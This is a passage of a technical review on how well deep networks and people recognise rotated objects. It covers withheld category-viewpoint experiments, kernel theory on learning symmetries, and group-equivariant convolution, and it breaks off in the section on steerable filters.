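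Another 2024 experiment, reported by Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, supports the earlier finding. The number of training images explained about 15% of the variation in accuracy among the networks tested, the type of training objective about 20%, network size about 5%, and the choice between convolutional networks and transformers very little. Ollikka and colleagues themselves cite the 2022 result when they suggest that Gemini may have had more or better training data. Their classifier results are best read as showing that SWAG's 3.6 billion images weren't enough to match people, not that more data doesn't help.

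### Other tests with people and networks

Al-Tahan and colleagues also provide the closest check on the main result. They showed 15 people 176 computer-generated objects, rotated in depth, for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask. People chose from 16 categories, so the incorrect options weren't drawn from one network's mistakes. People were consistently more accurate than the networks. Accuracy fell in a similar way for both as objects turned, and was especially low for views from the top or bottom. The networks again shared more errors with one another than with people. So the human advantage doesn't depend on using images selected with EfficientNet, and people have it even after a single brief glance.

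Two older experiments seem to contradict this. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), people saw cars, ships, motorcycles and animals for 25 milliseconds or less, followed by a mask. Rotation in depth was harder for both people and networks than changes in size, position or in-plane rotation. But the two networks, one with 8 layers and one with 19, were more accurate than people. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015), by the same group, had also found that a very deep network was more accurate than people at the largest changes of viewpoint.

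Training probably explains the difference. In the 2016 experiment, the researchers trained a new classifier on each network's features, using 300 rotated images per category. Each category had only about 16 three-dimensional models, so the test images almost certainly showed objects that had also appeared in the training images, from other angles. Ollikka and colleagues did no such training. The older result shows that the networks' features contained enough information to sort rotated objects into four groups, but it doesn't show that the networks could recognize unusual poses without training on them.

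The 2016 experiment also shows that the effect of viewing time depends on the task. On plain backgrounds, people were more than 90% accurate after 25 milliseconds, even with the largest rotations. They knew that every object would belong to one of four categories. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people might be shown any of 51 objects, and they learned the possible names only after the image disappeared.

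Some networks can also outperform people on unfamiliar views without training on them. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), researchers fine-tuned networks only on canonical views. When fine-tuning could change the whole network, the networks accurately classified noncanonical views of both flat and solid shapes, and did better than people. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to rely on the outline alone. That worked in their experiment, but it might not be enough to identify an everyday object seen end-on.

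Nobody seems to have repeated Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with the models of 2025 or 2026. Recent comparisons with people mostly test other abilities, and the models have done badly on them. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could match a scene after the viewpoint changed. GPT-5.6 Luna was right 31% of the time and a human observer 82%, with chance at 25%. When the viewpoint stayed the same, both were right every time. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that current models could usually tell that an object had turned, but were much worse than people at judging how far. Neither result shows how often these models would correctly identify objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 Flash had already come within about a point of people on that task in 2024, so a new test would need harder images or free naming to reveal any remaining difference.

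## Objects seen in training from only some viewpoints

Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemini 1.5 Flash generalizes well to unusual poses or had simply seen many rotated objects in training. The same doubt applies to any model whose training images nobody has cataloged by viewpoint. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a network from scratch on images they choose, leaving out certain views of certain objects.

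### A grid of categories and viewpoints

Such an experiment starts from a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. Each cell is a category-viewpoint combination. The researchers train the network on some cells and withhold the others for the test:

| | Front | Side | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | train | train | test |
| Car | test | train | train |
| Tank | train | test | train |

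A network trained on this grid has seen buses and other vehicles from behind, but never a bus from behind. To recognize one, it has to use what it learned from other views of buses or from rear views of other vehicles.

Ordinary photo collections have very few images for many combinations of object and viewpoint. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) points out that in many collections, a few classes have plenty of images and most have only a handful. Ideally, a classifier would learn from the large classes which changes don't affect an object's identity, and apply this to the small ones.

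Tests of pretrained networks give only indirect evidence about the effect of missing viewpoints. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that turning ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees lowered a network's accuracy by 4% for invertebrates, 45% for hoofed mammals and 55% for vehicles. The training photographs showed invertebrates in many rotations but most hoofed mammals in the same pose, which probably explains part of the difference. But insects and horses also differ in shape and texture. In a grid experiment, researchers choose which views each category lacks, so they can separate the effect of missing views from that of the category itself.

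### Madan and colleagues' experiments

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, ran this kind of experiment with two collections of vehicle images. The first, iLab-2M, has two million photographs of toys on a turntable. They used six categories (buses, cars, helicopters, monster trucks, planes and tanks), each seen from six directions, which makes 36 cells. They rendered the second, Biased-Cars, themselves. It has 15,000 street scenes with five car models. The viewing directions span a quarter turn, which they divided into five ranges of 18 degrees, making 25 cells.

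The researchers withheld one cell from each row and column for testing. They then trained networks on growing numbers of the remaining cells, with the same number of cells for every category and every viewpoint. The total number of training images stayed fixed, at 70,000 for iLab-2M and 3,400 for Biased-Cars, so any improvement came from the variety of the images and not from their number. For iLab-2M, each combination had about 3,900 training images when 18 cells were used and about 2,300 when 30 were used.

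The networks had to report both the category and the viewpoint. The main score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so 90% for category and 40% for viewpoint would give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. This score rose substantially on withheld combinations as the networks trained on more combinations. The same happened with handwritten digits that varied in position or size. The two accuracies didn't always rise steadily when scored separately, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of combinations.

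The result is encouraging, but Biased-Cars is a mild test of rotation. A network trained on 20 of the 25 cells sees each car model from four of the five ranges. A withheld view in the middle of the quarter turn is at most 9 degrees from a direction the network has seen for that car, and a view at either end is at most 18 degrees away. These gaps are wider with fewer training cells, so some of the improvement may come from narrowing them rather than from what the network learned about rotation from other cars. Neither collection included overturned vehicles.

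### A shortcut in incomplete grids

A network can also fail on a withheld combination because it has learned which combinations occur in training. In the small grid above, no bus is seen from behind. A network that learns this as a rule makes no mistakes in training but gets every rear view of a bus wrong. If each viewpoint appeared with only one category, the network could name the category from the viewpoint alone.

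Networks do use this shortcut. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, trained a network to identify 388 people from face photographs. The training set had ordinary photographs of everyone, but altered ones, for example blurred or turned by 90 degrees, of only some people. When very few people appeared in altered photographs, the network identified those people almost perfectly in new altered photographs. It mistook most altered photographs of everyone else for one of those few people, so it was treating the alteration as a clue to identity.

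As more people appeared in altered photographs, the clue became less useful. Accuracy on altered photographs fell for these people and rose for the others. The rise was large for changes of color and considerable for blurring. It was smallest for in-plane rotations of 90 or 180 degrees, at only a few percentage points, among the 12 alterations tested.

A low score on withheld combinations can therefore have two causes. The network may be unable to recognize a rotated face as the same face, or it may detect some resemblance but have learned that this person never appears rotated. Limiting the possible answers to people the network had never been shown rotated could separate these causes, but Zaidi and colleagues always included all 388 people.

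### Separate and shared networks

Madan and colleagues also compared two ways of learning category and viewpoint. In the shared design, one network computed a single set of features for both tasks, and only the final layers differed. In the separate design, each task had its own network. Both designs did well on new images of category-viewpoint combinations seen in training, but the separate networks did far better on combinations withheld from training. This was true for all five network types tested and for each task scored alone.

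The separate design uses twice as many units, so the researchers checked whether size explained its advantage. The separate networks still did much better when the researchers shrank them and widened the shared network, leaving the separate networks with an eighth as many units in total as the shared one. Designs that shared only their early layers fell in between, and did worse the more layers they shared.

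Madan and colleagues explain that a shared network has to preserve information about both category and viewpoint, which makes it harder for its units to become invariant to either one. The shortcut may also contribute, because a shared network has to compute the viewpoint anyway and its category output can easily use it to rule out categories.

This doesn't mean a good recognizer must discard pose, since monkeys' IT cortex retains that information. The problem in Madan and colleagues' experiments arose when one network had to learn both category and viewpoint from an incomplete set of combinations. An ordinary image classifier is more like the category network in their design with separate networks, because it isn't trained to report viewpoint.

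### Scoring individual units

Madan and colleagues examined the units in the networks' last convolutional layer to find out how networks generalize to withheld combinations. For each unit, they calculated the average activity for every cell of the grid, scaled to between 0 and 1. They then found the unit's preferred category, the one with the highest average activity across viewpoints.

The selectivity score compares the average activity for the preferred category, a, with the average for all other categories, b:

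selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

The invariance score measures how little the activity for the preferred category changes with viewpoint:

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

The specialization score is the geometric mean of the two:

specialization = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose a unit has an average activity of 0.8 for tanks and 0.2 for other vehicles. Its selectivity is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. If its activity for tanks varies by only 0.1 across viewpoints, its invariance is 0.9, and its specialization score is √0.54, or about 0.73. A unit with an activity of 1 for tanks seen from the front and 0 for everything else would have a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialization score would be 0. It can't help to recognize a tank from any other side.

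A unit can likewise specialize in viewpoint, for example by responding to side views of every vehicle. In the separate networks, every unit specialized in its network's task, while the shared network contained units of both kinds. Specialization scores rose as networks trained on more combinations, and were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. The differences were much larger for invariance than for selectivity.

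So specialization and accuracy on withheld combinations rose together. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Training on more combinations could raise both without either causing the other. The scores also measure each unit alone, but a network can recognize an object by combining many units that each respond to only a few views, as theories of stored views propose for the brain. Zaidi and colleagues found evidence that networks can recognize familiar combinations without invariant units. Their networks often recognized altered images of people whose altered images they had seen in training, even when few units were invariant to the alteration. Accuracy was closely related to invariance only for people whose altered images they had not seen.

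### Fully and partially seen objects

The grid experiments averaged results over all withheld cells, so they couldn't show which new orientations a network handles well. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021, later revised), Cooper, Harari and colleagues mapped accuracy across all three-dimensional rotations.

Each network learned to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 airplanes. The training images showed 10 to 40 of these objects in every orientation (fully seen) and the rest in only a narrow band of orientations (partially seen). The band covered a full turn around one axis but only narrow ranges of roughly 11 to 29 degrees around the other two, which is less than 1% of all possible orientations. The test showed the partially seen objects in orientations outside the band, and random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

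The researchers used airplanes, cars, and arms made of cubes like those in Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiment. Each training set had 200,000 images, 4,000 per object, regardless of how many objects were fully seen. They tested two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and the recurrent network CORnet-S. All four reached about 100% accuracy on new images of the familiar orientations.

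Accuracy outside the band grew with the number of fully seen objects, mainly in orientations that look like in-plane rotations of familiar ones. In many other orientations, accuracy stayed at or below chance. The pattern was similar for all four networks, and pretraining on ImageNet barely changed it.

### Predicting which orientations benefit

Cooper and colleagues built a formula to predict accuracy at each new orientation from three kinds of resemblance to the familiar band. Any two orientations of an object differ by a single rotation about some axis. Let φ be the angle of that rotation, and let ψ be the angle between its axis and the camera's line of sight. The first two parts of the formula are

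small-angle score = 1 − φ / 180°

in-plane score = |cos ψ|

For each score, the formula uses the familiar orientation that gives the highest value. The third part accounts for similar silhouettes, since an airplane has much the same outline from above and from below. It repeats both calculations after replacing each familiar orientation with the one that has the matching outline.

If an object has only one familiar orientation and is turned 150 degrees from it, the small-angle score is 0.17 whatever the axis. The in-plane score is 1 if the axis is the line of sight, and 0 if the axis is vertical and the camera is level with the object. The formula can therefore predict high accuracy for an in-plane turn and low accuracy for a turn in depth by the same angle.

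The formula passes each score through an S-shaped curve and adds the results. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured accuracies in every condition. The formula describes the pattern well, but this is a weaker test than it seems because the researchers fitted the curves to the same accuracies. Correlation also ignores the overall level of accuracy, so a network that scored 6% in some orientations and 2% in others could match the predicted pattern as well as one that scored 90% and 10%.

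As the number of fully seen objects grew, the in-plane score became a better predictor and the small-angle score a worse one. The added objects therefore helped mainly with in-plane rotation. The in-plane score was the better single predictor for airplanes and cars, while the small-angle score was better for the cube arms.

The shortcut could explain some of the failures. When 40 airplanes appear in every orientation and ten only in the band, the right answer for every training image outside the band is one of the 40. A network that learned this perfectly would score 0% on the test, which is below chance. But Cooper and colleagues also ran experiments with airplanes as the fully seen objects and cube arms as the partially seen ones. A network that could tell a cube arm from an airplane would be right 10% of the time by guessing among the ten cube arms. In the difficult orientations, accuracy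 still didn't exceed chance, which suggests that the networks couldn't tell the arms apart there.

In another experiment, the researchers randomly rotated all the training images in-plane. The networks became highly accurate in the orientations that had already benefited from the fully seen objects, but they remained at or below chance in the others. Seeing other objects from every side thus helped mainly with rotations that ordinary augmentation can supply more easily.

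Cooper and colleagues suspect that out-of-plane rotation is harder than in-plane rotation because it hides parts of the object. The lack of depth information in a single image is probably another reason. Logothetis and colleagues found a similar difference in monkeys.

*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports a milder version of this difference. Its networks were trained on as few as 50 objects from 10 classes, then given a five-option test on new classes. They were about 90% accurate when the objects changed in size, position, in-plane rotation, brightness or contrast, and about 70% accurate when the viewpoint changed. Chance was 20%, so some tolerance to viewpoint carried over to the new classes. The test measured matching rather than naming, since the networks had no labels for these classes, so the shortcut of linking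 an orientation to certain names couldn't hurt them. That may be one reason they did much better than Zaidi and colleagues' face network.

### How invariance might spread between objects

Cooper and colleagues propose that invariance spreads from fully seen to partially seen objects through features they share. For example, fully seen airplanes show the engines under their wings at every angle, so training can make a unit respond to such engines at many angles. A partially seen airplane with similar engines then activates the same unit, even in orientations missing from that airplane's training images.

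To test this idea, they compared each unit's average activity in the familiar band, a, with its average activity in a group of other orientations, b:

invariance = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

With activities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.86. Two silent units would look perfectly invariant, so the researchers counted only activity in the top 5%. They found three patterns:

- Invariance was higher for the orientations in which networks generalized than for those in which they didn't.
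- For partially seen objects, networks with more invariant units were also more accurate.
- A network's invariance for partially seen objects was usually within about 0.1 of its invariance for fully seen ones.

The close match could mean that invariance spreads between objects. But in-plane rotation may also change a unit's response less than rotation in depth does, whatever the object, in which case both groups would show the same pattern without one influencing the other. In fact, the fully seen objects also had low invariance in the difficult orientations, although the networks recognized them there almost perfectly. As in Zaidi and colleagues' experiment, networks could recognize what they had seen in training without invariant units.

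In the experiments that mixed airplanes and cube arms, accuracy on partially seen cube arms grew with the number of fully seen airplanes, even though cube arms have no wings or engines. If invariance spreads through shared features, some of those features must be as simple as edges and corners.

A stronger test would change the units themselves. For each image, Zaidi and colleagues could silence the 80% to 90% of units that were least active and lose less than 1% of accuracy overall, whereas silencing the active units left accuracy very low. This shows that recognition depends on the active units, but not that it depends on their invariance, because the researchers silenced invariant and variable units alike. To test invariance, they would need to silence only the invariant units, then an equal number of equally active but variable ones, and compare the effects on recognition of withheld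 combinations. Another test would vary how many features the two groups of objects share and measure whether generalization changes.

### Newer experiments with withheld combinations

More recent studies have used the same design for properties other than three-dimensional viewpoint. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on pairs of properties such as shape and color, or size and in-plane orientation. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 learned to identify the digit and its color in images of colored digits. Its accuracy on withheld combinations rose from 66.0% to 95.1% when the 60,000 training images covered 80% of the combinations instead of 40%. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 94.5%.

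More images of the same combinations helped much less. With up to four times as many, accuracy remained 60 to 80 points lower on withheld combinations than on familiar ones. However, each shape in that experiment appeared in only one color. The network could not learn from the training images whether a label referred to shape or color, so more of them could hardly have helped. Another experiment, with photographs of real objects, is more convincing. Each shape appeared in two of three colors, so the network could in principle distinguish shape from color, but additional images still did not help.

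Uselis and colleagues also proved that a network needs very few combinations if its features have a simple additive structure. In terms of category and viewpoint, the features of an image would be the sum of one part for the category and another for the viewpoint:

features(bus, back) = u(bus) + v(back)

The features of the withheld rear view of a bus then follow from three familiar combinations:

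features(bus, back) = features(bus, side) + features(car, back) − features(car, side)

If the parts are also independent enough of one another, two combinations for each category and each viewpoint are enough to recognize all the others. Networks trained from scratch came close to this structure only when they had seen more than about 75% of the combinations. Pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, partly had this structure.

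It is uncertain how well this structure could describe viewpoint. Painting a shape red changes it much the same way whatever the shape, but turning a bus around reveals different surfaces than turning a helicopter around. Features that describe those surfaces therefore can't be the sum of a category part and a viewpoint part. A sum could work for features that describe only an object's category and the direction it faces, but the network would first have to extract those features from the image.

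*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) tested pretrained image encoders on rendered scenes whose objects varied in shape, size and material. The researchers trained a second network to answer questions about each scene from the encoder's features, and withheld 20% of the possible objects for the test. With DINOv2's features, accuracy on withheld objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% when the number of different objects in training was roughly halved, and to 55.4% when it was roughly halved again, while accuracy on objects seen in training rose.

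The researchers also replaced the image features with a list of each object's true shape, size and material. The second network then answered almost every question about familiar objects correctly, but its accuracy on withheld objects still fell sharply when it had trained on few combinations. Identifying every property correctly therefore doesn't guarantee success on new combinations, because the second network can itself learn shortcuts.

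## Whether standard networks can learn rotation as a general rule

A child can turn a toy car and look at it from every side, but sees a wardrobe mostly from the front. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2025) use this kind of example to ask whether a network could learn from toys how objects look when they turn, and apply this to furniture. If it could, training images would need to show only some objects from every side; otherwise, they would need to include unusual views of nearly everything.

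Infants' real experience may not divide so neatly between objects they can hold and larger ones. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, analyzed images from cameras that 14 infants wore at mealtimes. They found no meaningful difference in variety between images of objects the infants could hold, such as cups, and images of larger ones, such as chairs and doors. But they compared whole images, mainly by color, so a chair seen from one side in changing surroundings would have counted as varied.

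### Groups, orbits and kernels

A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing one, always gives a member of the set. The eight rotations of a picture in steps of 45 degrees form a group, which is called cyclic because repeating the 45-degree rotation produces every member and then returns to the start. The orbit of a picture is the set of pictures the group makes from it, so a handwritten 5 has an orbit of eight images.

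A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression uses these scores to label a new input x:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k is the kernel, the xᵢ are the training examples, and the weights αᵢ are set so that f gives every training example its correct label. Poggio and Edelman's formula for stored views has the same form, with a bell-shaped kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that training a neural network becomes equivalent to kernel regression as its layers become infinitely wide. Each weight then moves so little during training that the kernel's similarity scores don't change. These scores depend on the network's design, not on the training images. This let Perin and Deny calculate what a very wide network would learn without training one.

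### The error on a missing pose

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with labels +1 and −1. Each consists of one image and its rotations, N images in all. The network trains on every image except one from class A, and the theory predicts the label the network will give the missing image.

Perin and Deny list the images alternately (A, B, A turned by one step, B turned by one step, and so on) and enter the similarity of each pair in a matrix. In the ideal case, similarity depends only on how far apart two images are in this list. For example, A at 0 degrees is as similar to A at 45 degrees as A at 45 degrees is to A at 90. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. With only two poses per class, it looks like this:

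| | A, upright | B, upright | A, upside down | B, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upright | 1 | d | s | d |
| B, upright | d | 1 | d | s |
| A, upside down | s | d | 1 | d |
| B, upside down | d | s | d | 1 |

The similarity between an image and its own upside-down copy is s, and the similarity between images of different classes is d.

A Fourier transform splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. The transform of one row of a circulant matrix gives the matrix's eigenvalues, λ, one for each frequency. A large eigenvalue means the kernel easily fits labels that vary at that frequency. The correct labels, +1, −1, +1, −1, alternate as fast as possible, so they form a single wave of the highest frequency, whose eigenvalue is λ_N.

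Let ε be the error on the missing image, so that the network predicts 1 − ε instead of 1. Kernel regression chooses the ε that minimizes

2N/λ_N − 2ε/λ_N + ε² × (average of 1/λ)

The average appears because an error at a single image contains every frequency equally. Setting the slope to zero gives

ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ)

The network still chooses the right class if ε is below 1, because its prediction is then closer to +1 than to −1.

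For the four images above, the eigenvalues are 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, which is λ_N. Suppose s is 0.2 and d is 0.4, so that the missing image looks more like the other class than like its own upright copy. This can happen with real digits. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The eigenvalues are 2.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the average of their inverses is 1.375. The error is therefore 2.5 / 1.375, or 1.82, and the network chooses the wrong class. Other similarities give different results:

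| Similarity to own rotated copy (s) | Similarity to the other class (d) | Error | Predicted label (correct answer +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Failure becomes a narrow success if the classes are further apart (a lower d) or if smaller rotation steps make an image more like its rotated copy (a higher s). A network that had learned rotation as a rule would succeed in all three cases, because the missing image is always the upright one turned by 180 degrees. Kernel regression instead interpolates, filling the gap from neighboring images, so it succeeds only if the missing image is similar enough to the right training images.

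The error falls to zero as s approaches 1, where the kernel no longer distinguishes between rotated copies. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions treats shifted copies of an image as the same, but a network must be specifically designed to do this for rotated copies.

Images of real digits don't alternate as evenly as the theory requires, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the matrix to make it circulant. They had no theoretical justification for this step, but the formula then closely tracked the exact kernel errors for most designs. It worked less well for the convolutional network that averages over positions. That network made only small errors on rotated digits, although nothing in its design guarantees this. Perin and Deny suspect it detects small details that stay similar when a digit turns.

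### The rotated-digit experiments

Perin and Deny also trained ordinary networks on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. They rotated every image to eight angles and withheld the upright pose of one digit, such as 5. The networks saw 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. They repeated this with each digit in turn, using a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

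All three networks recognized new images in familiar combinations of digit and pose about as well as their training images, but they did considerably worse on the withheld pose. Networks sometimes "grok" a task, meaning they begin to generalize long after fitting the training examples, so the researchers also tried training for more than 1,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 20, but this didn't help.

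Accuracy on the withheld pose improved gradually as the number of angles increased, until the networks generalized successfully. But adding angles also brings the withheld pose closer to the nearest training pose of the same digit, which is 45 degrees away with eight angles and would be 10 degrees away with 36. In a smaller experiment with 13 images per digit, the theory's predicted accuracy and a trained network's accuracy rose in much the same way, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had discovered a rule.

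Some of the failures may have other causes. An upside-down 9 looks like an upright 6, so withholding upright 6s still leaves similar images labeled "9" in the training set. Even a network that had learned rotation perfectly could misclassify the withheld 6s, and the same applies to 9s, but this affects only two of the ten digits. The networks could also have learned that no upright digit is a 5, the same kind of shortcut that Zaidi and colleagues' face network used.

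*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared PointNet++, a standard network for point clouds, with a rotation-invariant network. Their accuracy differed by an average of 10.3 percentage points at angles used in training and 10.1 at angles in between. PointNet++ therefore did as well at new angles as at familiar ones, but every new angle was within 10 degrees of a familiar one. Much larger gaps, such as those left when a wardrobe is seen only from the front, would be a harder test.

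*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* provides independent evidence that networks transfer rotation invariance poorly between classes. The researchers trained networks on randomly rotated Japanese characters, with 4,828 images in the largest class and only five in the smallest. They rotated test images and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Predictions were much less stable for small classes, even when the networks saw every class equally often during training. The same pattern appeared when all classes had the same number of original images and differed only in how many rotated copies the networks saw.

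### Networks that change their features

The theory's most questionable premise is that the similarity scores never change. Real networks have finite width and learn new features, which could make a rotated 5 more similar to an upright one. Perin and Deny acknowledge that such networks might learn symmetries in some cases.

How much data a network needs to learn a general rule can depend on whether its features change during training. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in modular addition, where a network adds two numbers below p and gives the remainder after division by p. They proved that networks with essentially fixed features can't generalize unless they train on at least a constant fraction of all possible sums, however large p is. Networks whose features change can generalize from a fraction that shrinks as p grows.

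Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, used a form of kernel regression that repeatedly adjusts its features. After training on a random half of all sums with p = 61, the model answered all the others correctly, and its features encoded the symmetries of the task. But when they withheld every sum of a number with itself, such as 7 + 7, it got all of those sums wrong. Also removing one random training example raised its accuracy to 98% with one of the two kernels tested.

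This happened because the remaining examples came in complete pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. The method learned that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which doesn't help with 7 + 7. Removing one example broke the pattern and forced the method to find other symmetries. So a system can learn a symmetry from examples, but which one it learns may depend on small details of the training set.

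It isn't clear how far this applies to pictures. In modular addition, the symmetries connect all pairs of numbers with the same answer. Rotation connects different views of one handwritten 5 but can't turn one person's 5 into another's. Tomàs and colleagues note that most datasets lack the complete symmetry of their task. *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also finds that feature learning can help a network discover an unknown symmetry, but Perin and Deny point out that the paper defines symmetry differently.

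Standard networks can become invariant to rotation if every class appears at every angle in training. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that the average output of many infinitely wide networks is then exactly equivariant, even for images unlike those in training. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width. In the wardrobe example, the difficulty is that some classes are missing some views, which augmentation can supply for in-plane rotation.

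### When tolerance does spread between objects

Another experiment in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* gave more encouraging results. The researchers trained a network to judge whether two images showed the same object, using rotated images of objects from ten classes. On ten new classes, it was 96.6% accurate for objects rotated within the image plane and 82.7% for objects seen from different viewpoints. A similar network trained without rotated images scored about 51% in both tests, where guessing yields 50%.

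The network was never trained on the new classes, so it can't have interpolated between known views of them. It may have relied on simple properties that rotation doesn't change, such as how elongated an object is, which would often be enough to tell a guitar from a sofa. Even so, what it learned from one set of objects helped with another.

This doesn't directly contradict the digit experiments, because training on matching rewards a network for treating two views of an object alike, whereas a classifier is rewarded only for giving the right label. The researchers also warn that a network may lose its tolerance when retrained to name new classes.

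The results of Cooper and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory, because their networks did learn names, and seeing some airplanes in all orientations helped them recognize other airplanes after large in-plane rotations. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their designers haven't built in. Their evidence is convincing for networks whose features change little during training, and for small networks trained from scratch on digits, but the conclusion is too strong as a general statement.

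Changing the training objective also seems to help larger pretrained networks. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 on synthetic images and tested it on new printed objects. The model's accuracy was 68.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5% when the training also encouraged similar features for rotated images.

### Learning the rotation itself

Another approach is to have the network learn an operation that it can repeat. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a network f together with an operator φ that changes the features as if the digit had turned by 36 degrees. If x₁ and x₂ are the same digit turned by k₁ and k₂ steps, training makes

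φ^(−k₁) f(x₁) ≈ φ^(−k₂) f(x₂)

Undoing each rotation should give the same features. To recognize a new image, the program tries undoing every possible rotation and keeps the version closest to a set of stored examples. This resembles the mental rotation that Jolicoeur proposed for naming rotated objects.

The network was trained on digits rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction. With the operator, accuracy stayed nearly constant all the way to 180 degrees, while an otherwise similar network without it became much less accurate beyond 72 degrees. Since 180 degrees is 108 degrees from the nearest training angle, too far for simple interpolation between neighboring poses, repeating a learned step had worked as a general rule for rotation.

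The method requires telling the network how far each training image has been turned, which is more help than a child gets. The researchers also left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6. Nobody has yet shown that such methods generalize to unseen transformations in large, complex datasets.

Dinh and Deny needed only one layer to compute suitable features for in-plane rotation, but they don't know how many layers rotation in depth would require. Rotation in depth can also reveal surfaces hidden in the original image, such as the back of a wardrobe, and even a perfect rule for turning solid shapes couldn't supply them.

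## Networks built to respect rotation

Dinh and Deny trained their network to learn how rotation changes its features. Designers can instead build this relationship into the network's structure, so that it holds before training starts. Convolutional networks do this for shifts by using the same filters everywhere in the image. A network can do the same for rotation by also applying rotated copies of its filters.

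### Group convolution

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, introduced group convolution, which applies every filter at every rotation in a chosen group and keeps track of which rotation produced which response. With four rotations, 90 degrees apart, the response at position p and rotation r is

response(p, r) = Σ image(q) × filter(r⁻¹(q − p))

where the sum runs over the pixels q. Without r, this is ordinary convolution.

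A filter of four squares, with +1 in the top two and −1 in the bottom two, responds to a bright area above a dark one. The table gives its responses to patches of four pixels, where a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. All turns are counterclockwise.

| Patch | Filter at 0° | Filter at 90° | Filter at 180° | Filter at 270° | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright top half | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
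| Same patch turned 90° | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Same patch turned 180° | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All bright | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the patch by 90 degrees moves each response one column to the right, and the last one wraps around to the first column, so the four responses are equivariant. Their maximum is invariant because it stays at 2 however the edge is turned, and it still distinguishes the edge from a blank patch. Taking this maximum is called pooling over rotations.

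The network shouldn't pool over rotations too early, because pooling discards each edge's orientation. A filter in the second layer might detect a corner as a horizontal edge next to a vertical one. To turn this filter, the network rotates the arrangement and advances each edge's own rotation by one step, so it finds the corner at all four angles. If the network had pooled after the first layer, both edges would score 2, as would two horizontal edges in a row, and it couldn't distinguish a corner from a straight line.

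Cohen and Welling tested group convolutions on handwritten digits turned to random angles. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of them. Replacing its convolutions with group convolutions and pooling over rotations in every layer cut the error to 3.21%. A version that pooled over rotations only at the end reached 2.28%, using half as many filters as the ordinary network to keep the number of parameters about the same.

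Group convolution also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of mostly upright objects. Using the four rotations cut one network's error from 9.44% to 8.84%, and adding mirror images cut it further to 7.59%, so most of the gain came from mirroring. Rotation probably helped because edges and corners occur at many angles even in upright objects.

In principle, a network that pools over the four rotations at the end gives a photograph the same label when it is turned on its side, even if the network trained only on upright photographs. Because the network treats the upright and sideways pictures as identical, Perin and Deny's theory predicts no error on a pose missing from training. Cohen and Welling didn't test their photograph classifiers this way.

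### Continuous angles

Covering a full turn in steps of 10 degrees would take 36 copies of each filter and still miss the angles in between. Steerable filters avoid this because a few of them, added in the right proportions, reproduce the filter at any angle. For a suitably smooth edge filter, two are enough:

response at angle θ = r₀ cos θ + r₉₀ sin θ

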